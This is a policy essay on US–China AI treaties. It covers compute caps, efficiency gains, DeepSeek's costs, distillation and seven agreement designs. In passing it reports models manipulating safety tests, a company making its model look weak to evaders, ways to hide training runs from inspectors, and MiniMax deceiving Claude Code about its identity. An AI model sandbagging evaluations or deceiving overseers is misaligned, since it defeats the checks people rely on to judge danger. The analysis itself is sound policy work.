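MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each score on an index of ten tests, it tracks how the least compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median gain in efficiency was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores the author trusted most was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

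MIRI's figure is so much higher mainly because it measures catching up. The second developer to reach a level knows that it can be done, often knows roughly how, and can train on the first model's answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to have been trained on another model's answers, and MIRI includes them. MIRI also scored each model at its highest reasoning effort. Models that reason for longer before answering look more efficient on this measure, because the extra computing isn't counted as training.

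Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that MIRI's method was unreliable because it gave yearly gains from 1.2 to more than 19,000, depending on the score and on how strictly the author filtered the data. He also suspected that two models built with unusually large amounts of compute were driving the result, but withdrew that point when MIRI's author dropped both and still got 16 to 44. Shah agreed that three is too low for catching up. Their forecasts of the same quantity a year ahead were closer than their argument suggests, with MIRI's author expecting a twentyfold fall and Shah about a thirteenfold one.

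The right figure for a treaty depends on whether anyone has already trained a dangerous model when the governments sign it. If someone has, a cheat only has to catch up, and 13 to 20 is a reasonable guess. If no one has, the cheat has to be the first to train one, and three to nine is more likely. (Nine is the *Rosetta Stone* estimate for the models that made the best use of their compute.) Signing early therefore makes a cap last longer.

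### Two years under a fixed cap

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and the cap never changes. A secret run of that size would need about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 180 days. After two years of better methods, a run of the same size would produce a more capable model.

| Yearly gain | What a legal run of 10^26 FLOP is worth in today's FLOP | Chips needed to match today's 10^26 run in secret | Power |
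|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1,800 | 2.4 MW |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 450 | 0.6 MW |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^28 | 60 | 0.09 MW |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^29 | 4 or 5 | 0.006 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which satellite detection failed below 10 megawatts. Even in the first row, the secret site would draw only a quarter of that. In the last row it would fit under a desk, but that row applies only to copying something that already exists.

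A fixed cap on training compute would still slow AI progress. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed constant. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would therefore cut progress to a little over half its previous pace, if research continued as before. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the previous pace.

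Efficiency gains weaken a limit on computing power more for advocates' purposes than for hawks'. Hawks want to be sure that China can't get ahead by cheating. If both countries know the same methods, a secret Chinese run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has five times the effect of a legal American one, and it needs 80,000 H100s whether it happens this year or in two years. Advocates worry about capabilities that would be dangerous in anybody's hands, and legal models get closer to those every year.

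Hawks have more reason to worry if one country finds a better method and keeps it secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the example of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. They cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A country that found something similar could train at the cap and get the same result as if it had used seven times as much compute. It would have broken no rule, and counting chips would not reveal the discovery.

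### What DeepSeek did

The best-known example of efficiency is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version that reasons at length before answering, a month later. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading AI companies, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. People repeated the claim that training had cost less than $6 million.

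According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

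The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek wrote that the total left out its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which engineers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of renting the chips for one successful run by a team that already knew what to do.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The formulas predict how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given size, not how good the model will be, so they can't explain why V3 came close to the best American models.

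In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that turning V3 into a reasoning model had cost only $294,000 on 512 chips, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, and that the company denied R1 had depended on rivals' output. A year later, the NSA, CISA and FBI contradicted the company in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), saying that DeepSeek had used American models to generate training data since at least late 2024. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of that data.

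The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, in which case part of the list does not apply to the versions that frightened investors.

DeepSeek's V3 used about 3 percent of 10^26 FLOP, so a cap at that level would have allowed it, but MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 would have banned it. At the power use assumed above, its 2,048 chips would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, so satellites would probably have missed them if DeepSeek had wanted to hide the chips.

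### Copying from the leader

Companies routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They train the small model on the large one's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.

The agencies say that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have distilled American models without permission, extracting billions of tokens (fragments of words) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy. The companies allegedly got around American companies' ban on Chinese users by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and spreading their requests over pools of premium accounts. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

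A cap on compute would miss almost all of this. Ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, so training on them would add almost nothing to a company's total compute. Most of the computation took place earlier, in an American data centre, when the stronger model learned to produce those answers. Inspectors in China could therefore count every chip-hour correctly without learning why the model performed so well.

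But a company that learns by copying needs a model to copy. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3. British government testers had K3 by August. That is very fast, but it put Moonshot close behind Anthropic, not ahead. If American companies stopped at a cap, Chinese companies could reach about the same level by copying, but they would have to do all the development themselves for anything better. Copying is therefore much more useful for catching up than for breakout. The American level isn't a strict ceiling, though, since a company can combine the best abilities of several American models and add its own training.

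If Chinese AI depends mainly on copying American models through distillation, a slowdown by American companies would slow the Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. A hawk who believes this should find it hard to argue that China would race ahead during an American pause. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could pace AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. However, the Carnegie Endowment calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" even with far less computing power, which supports the view that China's success doesn't come mainly from copying.

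American companies can also make copying harder without any agreement. The agencies advise them to check customers' identities, watch for accounts that are active around the clock, and send suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures, such as varying the reasoning a model shows.

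A government could also cheat by training a large model in secret and using its answers to train small, legal ones, which it would declare to inspectors. The small models would be suspiciously good for their size, and inspectors could treat that as a reason to demand the full training records.

### Would a cap slow the research too?

Engineers find better methods by running experiments, so a limit on compute might also slow gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares old and new methods at the same small scale, provides some support for this. For models as good as a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested since LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, together improved efficiency only about eightfold. The gains are much larger in bigger models, so a laboratory limited to tiny experiments might discard a good idea because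 it barely helped at that size.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP is far less restrictive than that. One run at the cap uses as much compute as a hundred experiments of 10^24 FLOP, each a billion times larger than the small ones in that comparison. To slow research, a treaty would have to limit the total compute a company uses for experiments, or require permission for fairly small runs. A cap on only the largest runs might speed up the research, since companies that can't improve their models by using more chips will put more money into better methods.

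The same work also found that progress is uneven. Measured logarithmically, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain at the scale of 2023. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. A cap could hold up well for a long time if the next big step takes ten years, but it could fail almost at once if that step comes next year.

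Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems that do research could keep improving their own software in an accelerating loop, hardware limits would not prevent them from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Whether such a loop is possible depends partly on how much compute the automated researchers would need for their experiments. If they needed a lot, a limit on chips would still constrain them.

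### Lowering the cap

Negotiators could write a falling cap into the treaty. To cancel a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. To cancel a sixfold yearly gain, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3.

Choosing the rate would be difficult because the estimates disagree so much. If the governments cut the cap threefold each year but efficiency rose sixfold, then after three years the largest legal models would have eight times the effective compute that the governments intended. The schedule would also affect more people over time, because a cap of 10^26 concerns a few rich companies but one of 10^23 would reach universities and small firms.

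A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. Suppose inspectors could reliably find any secret site with more than 1,000 H100s, which is far better than Koopmanschap and Barten think possible against a determined government. They could enforce the cap until the secret run that it was meant to prevent needed only 1,000 chips instead of 16,000. The number of years that takes is

log(16,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ log(yearly gain),

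which is about two and a half years at three times, a year and a half at six, and 11 months at twenty. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP would last about two years longer at the slowest of those rates, but it would permit ten times more training from the beginning.

The limit on cluster size in MIRI's draft agreement has the same problem. Scher and colleagues say the size above which inspectors must monitor a cluster would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep up with gains in efficiency. The current limit is 16 H100s, so after three years it would be less than one H100. Inspectors would then be monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

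### Limiting abilities or research instead

A treaty could limit what models can do instead of how companies train them, for example by banning any model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without help. Better training methods would not weaken such a rule. But inspectors can test a model only after it exists. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty has to stop developers before they train a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict when an ability will appear. A government would also never submit a secret model for testing.

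Tests could still help set the cap. If the best legal models came close to a dangerous ability, the two governments could lower the cap at once, without agreeing on how fast efficiency had risen. But they would need to trust each other's test results, and a company that wanted to keep training would have a reason to make its model look weak.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt can't last without limits on research as well. Their proposed agreement would ban work that makes general AI more capable, while allowing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that each used only methods from an approved list. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so inspectors could interview many of them. AI Frontiers proposes placing inspectors alongside laboratory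 staff, so they could see research projects as well as hardware.

The hawks' objections are strongest against a ban on research. The R Street Institute says a compliant AI research programme is "indistinguishable" from one that breaks a treaty. That is an exaggeration for large training runs but much closer to the truth for research, since a better method may be only a few pages of mathematics. Checking training runs against a list of approved methods would catch someone who used a new method in a declared run, but not someone who saved it for later. An American ban on publishing research would also be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which would add to the asymmetry between the two political systems.

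### Gains that come from running the model

Since late 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which is a problem for a cap on training computation. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about 5 percent as much as training V3, so a company could add it to a legal model and stay far below 10^26 FLOP. Much of the benefit comes from the computation that R1 does for each answer, which a training cap doesn't count.

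A treaty could close part of the gap by counting all the compute that goes into a model, including later training and the compute used to generate its training data. Limiting the compute models use to answer users would be much harder, because businesses and hospitals would depend on those models. Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training, which is another reason they want training to stop before anyone has produced a dangerous model.

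Some dangerous tasks also need very little computation. MIRI's author cites research in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks at an average cost of about $24 each. No practical limit on running models would stop attacks that cheap. Limits would do more against tasks that need enormous numbers of model copies working together, such as automated AI research, and these tasks would show up as heavy use of thousands of chips.

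Running a model gets cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of better hardware and competition. The same research attributes about a threefold fall each year to better methods, so a limit on running models would weaken over time much as a limit on training does.

If more of AI's power comes from running models, each country's total number of chips matters more and the size of any one training run matters less. That favours the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. A hawk might therefore find a cap on training less dangerous than it first looks, because American companies would keep a large advantage in everything the cap didn't cover. For the same reason, Chinese negotiators might ask for a limit on total chips instead.

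## Which kinds of agreement could work without trust?

Inspectors will miss some cheating under any limit, so an agreement between rivals has to leave each side tolerably safe if the other breaks it. Hawks, advocates and people in between have proposed at least seven designs with that aim.

| Design | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | How cheating would come to light | What happens then |
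|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure first, agreement later | Chip sales now, modest limits on its AI later | Nothing now, limits on its AI later | Superior American AI | Unspecified reprisals |
| Slowing within the American lead | Some speed | Nothing at first | Evaluators in American companies, spies in China | American companies speed up again |
| Throttling in exchange for pacing | The option of throttling China | Some speed | Whatever checks the deal includes | Washington throttles China |
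| Warning signs and brakes | The right to pass agreed danger points | The same | Company records and inspection | Penalties large enough to deter |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Its lead and most frontier research | Its hope of taking the lead, and most frontier research | Chip tracking, inspectors and interviews | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Threatened sabotage | Any dash for superintelligence | The same | Spies and satellites | Cyberattacks, then worse |
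| Confidence-building measures | A little secrecy | A little secrecy | Often nobody would notice | More mistrust |

### Spending the American lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He says progress has been much faster since about the summer because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

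His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic has committed itself to this step alone.
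2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want training to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he would keep the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. His company, Anthropic, worries so much about a Chinese lead because dictators have always needed many people to watch and arrest their opponents, and it argues that powerful AI could remove that constraint.

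If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, American companies can delay their work by no more than the length of their lead before China catches up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so with a lead of seven or eight months he needs China to slow down too.

Chinese AI might slow down without an agreement if American AI did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies benefit from following American ones closely. They copy American models through distillation, and they buy training data and practice tasks for less a few months after American companies have paid full price. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow so closely. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the top American laboratories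 have about sixteen times as much compute as Chinese ones. The institute thinks this should give the American laboratories a thirteen-month lead, and that Chinese ones make up half of it through distillation.

If that is right, the United States could delay its own progress by a little over a year, the low end of what Amodei wants. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it accounts for a thirteen-month lead, American companies could give up half their chips and lose only about three months. Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, starting from a national advantage of about nine to one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, and suggests limiting American companies first and extending the limits abroad later.

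ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence on distillation scarce. American companies have also begun hiding their models' reasoning from customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding it has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies have already lost much of the help that a slowdown would take away, so a slowdown would hold them back less.

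Bessent gave the hawks' reply four days before the essay appeared. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Leavy (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei told CBS News that this difficulty was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

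Some safety advocates think Amodei asks for too little. Alex Amadori of the advocacy group ControlAI, responding to an earlier Amodei essay, wrote in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and that limiting its deployment would not be enough. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to another of Amodei's proposals on the grounds that an AI nobody can control would not respect the coalition's borders. Evaluators inside Anthropic can tell Americans a lot about that company but nothing about DeepSeek, and the September plan answers both objections only in its third step, which is also its vaguest.

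In a second essay, Amodei turned to American legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that essay's five principles, which include outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Does a bigger lead bring Beijing to terms?

McGuire expects a bigger American lead to make China negotiate, while Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, expect China to refuse permanent second place. They could both be right, because a bigger lead makes racing and a freeze less attractive to Beijing.

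Suppose Beijing scores 10 if it catches up and −20 if it falls hopelessly behind, and loses another 2 because racing is dangerous. Under a deal that froze the two countries' positions, it would lose 1 for every month of the American lead. Here is Beijing's choice today and after a successful pressure campaign. (The scores and chances are illustrative.)

| | Today | After pressure |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 8 months | 20 months |
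| China's chance of catching up without a deal | 50% | 10% |
| Beijing's average score without a deal | −7 | −19 |
| Beijing's score if a deal freezes the lead | −8 | −20 |
| Longest lead Beijing would accept in a deal | 7 months | 19 months |

Beijing refuses the freeze both times. Pressure hurts it badly but also makes the freeze worse for it by the same amount. The last row is more encouraging for McGuire. After the pressure campaign, Washington could offer to let its lead shrink from twenty months to fifteen. Beijing would do better by accepting, and the United States would still be further ahead than it is now. So pressure may work if Washington gives back some of the lead it gained.

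The pressure campaign may also backfire. If each month of permanent inferiority lowered Beijing's payoff by 1.5 points instead of 1, the freeze would be worse for Beijing than racing, by 5 points today and by 11 after the campaign.

Whether China would accept a freeze depends heavily on how its leaders rate their chances of catching up. If they were as pessimistic as Lin Junyang of Alibaba and put those chances at 20 percent, their score without a deal would already be −16, and they would do much better by accepting a freeze at eight months. Nobody has offered them one, so it is only a guess that they would refuse.

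The pressure campaign would also take time. If tighter controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, the US lead would take two years to grow from eight months to twenty. Even if they stopped it completely, that would take one year. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that even denying China all the benefits of following closely would produce a lead of only thirteen or fourteen months, well short of the eighteen to twenty-four that McGuire wants. This timetable is too slow for somebody who shares Amodei's fear about the next six to twelve months, but acceptable to somebody who expects the serious danger in the 2030s.

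McGuire and Salib also disagree about what Beijing could gain by cooperating. McGuire would leave export controls out of the bargain, whereas Goldstein and Salib would make the pressure on Beijing part of the exchange, as their article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", indicates. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only if that person also believes you won't shoot if they stop. If Beijing expects controls to tighten whatever it does, the threat of them gives it no reason to slow down.

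Goldstein and Salib's bargain has its own weaknesses. Hawks who want the controls to last would object to trading them for a promise, particularly one that inspectors can't fully check. Advocates worry about the period before Beijing gives in, when China would have strong reasons to train as much as it could on the chips it already had.

### What Chinese writers answer

Chinese critics of Amodei mostly complain that he wants cooperation and containment at once. He writes in his essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). But Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei openly seeks to widen the American lead in the same essay (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United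 States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

These are reasons to distrust Amodei, but they don't show that his plan would fail. A Global Times editorial made a more substantial argument. According to The Straits Times, the editorial said that excluding China from global AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely. The Toda Peace Institute has a similar objection to coalitions of democracies, so the argument doesn't come only from Beijing.

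Many observers read a post by China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the September talks, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that favours pacing. CCTV asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also asked Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies, with third-party audits of firms such as Anthropic.

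That second demand resembles the step Amodei has already offered. An American negotiator could accept embedded evaluators in American laboratories and ask for the same in Chinese ones. The think tank adds that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and that Washington has restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open models unrestricted. Beijing could still say that a state law and an unpublished federal arrangement prove little.

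Xiao makes a smaller request, that neither government announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Washington announced restrictions on renting chips just before the Shenzhen summit. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has let Americans choose most of the subjects. The closest thing to an offer is a Chinese suggestion, quoted by the Center for American Progress, of "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. None of the Chinese writers cited here names a limit on training that Beijing would accept.

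### Chips for safety

Washington could try to break the deadlock with a chips-for-safety trade. The United States would loosen its export controls, as Beijing keeps asking, and China would promise limits or safeguards on its AI. According to Singer, Washington rejected such a deal in 2024, and neither government has announced one since.

Washington has since loosened some controls. When the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, it asked for 25 percent of the proceeds but did not ask for any promise about safety. American negotiators therefore have less to offer than in 2024, and Beijing may also value further loosening less, since Chinese companies have ordered few H200s.

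Hawks reject trading chips for a promise from Beijing because a chip delivered this year will work for several years, while Beijing could break its promise next month. McGuire says that letting China catch up and then hoping for good faith would gamble with American security. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

Many advocates of slowing down reject it too, because the United States would need its lead in chips to slow down safely. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice on global problems, argues that China could not keep up without American help. By the earlier arithmetic, selling China three million H200s would roughly double its computing power. If each doubling is worth about three months, the sale would use up almost half of a seven-month lead before American companies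 had slowed down at all.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would be safer than selling them. If the chips stayed in data centres in Malaysia or Japan, inspectors could visit them, and Washington could cut off access on the day it discovered a breach. Both sides could at least take back what they had given. Beijing would see this as a weakness, because its companies would depend on a supply that Americans could end for any reason. The November rules also blocked much of this renting, although Washington could allow it again.

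### Brakes agreed in advance

Wagman wants the governments to agree beforehand on signs of approaching danger, and on which kinds of development must slow or pause when one appears. Her signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate tests, a jump in biological or hacking ability, an unusual rise in compute, and training methods that make it harder for humans to see what a system is doing. She thinks it is a mistake to negotiate how fast AI should move.

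She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Outsiders could detect only one of her signs, the rise in compute, from chip counts and electricity use. The others appear in laboratory records, which evaluators like those Amodei proposes could read in America. But Wagman points out that such evaluators don't solve the problem between the two countries.

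American companies would probably meet most of the danger signs first, because they are ahead. The governments would have to decide whether a sign reached in one country should stop companies in that country only or in both. Under the first rule, American companies would stop and Chinese companies would continue for about seven months, until they caught up. Under the second, China would stop in second place. Hawks would reject the first rule, and Salib expects Beijing to reject the second. A rule that slowed the leader more than the follower, without stopping either, might satisfy both sides, but negotiators would have to agree on the size of the lead to write it.

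The tests are the weak point for an advocate, because a model that is better at manipulating them is less likely to trigger the brake.

Wagman once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. It has no courts or police. Member governments review one another's laws, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Chipmakers and cloud companies could use a similar list for AI to see which countries to avoid. This might work on a small country hosting a secret data centre, but it would have less force against the United States or China, neither of which has ever appeared on the task force's lists.

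### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would postpone machines that outperform humans at everything, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build them safely. Governments could introduce it in stages. Its drafters acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI abilities, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of that abuse.

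Hawks object most to giving up the US lead. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, China would have no competitor. The treaty's low ceiling makes secret violations easier, since 160 chips would be enough to break it. If inspectors found a breach, the treaty would let members use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. An advocate might accept all this in principle and still worry that long negotiations would delay weaker measures governments could adopt now.

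Anthropic has set a similar standard for a pause without promising to meet it. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations, which quotes this standard in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls it an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Two governments would need much clearer wording, because people have read Anthropic's proposal very differently. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called it an initiative to pause frontier development, with strict limitations, while ControlAI published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause".

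### Sabotage instead of inspection

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would never let a rival build superintelligence alone, and would attack the rival's data centres, first by hacking and if necessary with explosives. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it is likely to happen anyway, and that governments should make it more stable.

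Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probabilities:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

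Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI. That chance rises to 39 percent if each probability is ten points higher and falls to 15 percent if each is ten points lower.

Critics say nobody would know when to attack, because a training run can grow by a few percent at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country fire on them, but they are more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired. He also expects an attacker to begin with hacking and small acts of sabotage, which would show the other side where the limits are and leave time to negotiate.

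The threat of sabotage restrains the United States more than China, because most of the world's AI compute is in large American data centres whose locations are known. A secret Chinese site in a converted factory would be safe from sabotage until it was found, so the hawks' worry about hidden chips applies here too. Delaney thinks both countries would want good verification in this situation, to reassure each other that neither was about to break out.

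Many hawks would dislike the policies that follow. Delaney says that people who prefer this balance to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest protection against state hackers, because rivals need to see inside. Weaker protection would also make it easier for China to steal the models. Advocates' main objection is the chance of nuclear war, which Delaney counts against the strategy. He thinks it could still be worth the risk if preventing a loss of control is almost impossible without a long pause.

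### Measures that limit nothing

War on the Rocks argues for setting arms control aside for now. New START expired in February 2026, great powers show little interest in a replacement, and none of them knows how much military advantage AI will bring. Confidence-building measures require much less, and the Cold War superpowers agreed on several. The 1963 hotline helped Washington and Moscow avoid misunderstandings during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on ways to keep incidents at sea from becoming crises. In 1987 they set up centres to exchange warnings, and these began handling cyber incidents too in 2013.

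The record also shows that such measures do little to restrain governments. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, months after Russian hackers had stolen the Democrats' emails. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks argues that regular exchanges are useful even if they stop, because a sudden silence can serve as an early warning. It also warns that the negotiations can become an end in themselves. Hawks share that worry, while advocates object that a hotline would do nothing to slow a dangerous training run.

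Xiao would start with an even smaller step, in which each government names people the other can call in an AI emergency. These contacts would need to know which experts to ask, because in both countries officials have the authority to act but most of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies and universities.

The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their research on making AI controllable. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, since Chinese companies could use the methods in models that people around the world download. This is one of the few ideas that requires nothing of Beijing. But RAND has warned that some of these methods can also make a model more useful for censorship or hacking, so Americans would have to choose what to publish.

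### If Beijing means to cheat

Suppose the hawks are right, and Beijing would sign a limit and break it whenever it expected to go unseen. The damage would depend on how much the United States had slowed, how long the cheating lasted and how far ahead the Americans were when they began. If China secretly continued at full speed, it would catch up after this many months:

| American slowdown | With an 8-month lead | With a 20-month lead |
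|---|---|---|
| One quarter slower | 32 | 80 |
| Half speed | 16 | 40 |
| Complete halt | 8 | 20 |

A hidden programme would probably take longer, but the times still separate the designs fairly well.

The treaty against superintelligence would work only if the hawks are wrong or inspectors become far better than they are today, because it combines a complete halt at the frontier with a ceiling that is very easy to break in secret. A chips-for-safety trade would also work only if the hawks are wrong, since Beijing could keep the chips after breaking its promise. Wagman's brakes would work only if outsiders could read Chinese laboratories' records.

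Hotlines would work without trust, because the only way to cheat on one is to stay silent. The threat of sabotage would work in part, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it would do little about a site that nobody had found. Goldstein and Salib's bargain would work only if Washington noticed the cheating and could still punish China afterwards, which would be easier if China relied on rented chips than if it had bought them.

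A limited American slowdown with chip controls still in place is the least vulnerable to these doubts, because it doesn't depend on a Chinese promise. But it would be hard to know when to end the slowdown. American officials would have to estimate China's hidden progress, and a president who had slowed American companies might not want to hear that the US had lost its lead.

Iran hid the Natanz enrichment plant for about two years. Suppose America had an eight-month lead at the start. A Chinese programme hidden for two years would overtake America if America halted or worked at half speed, but not if it slowed by a quarter. With a twenty-month lead, America could work at half speed for more than three years without being overtaken, so McGuire's pressure would make Amodei's slowdown safer if there were time to apply the pressure first.
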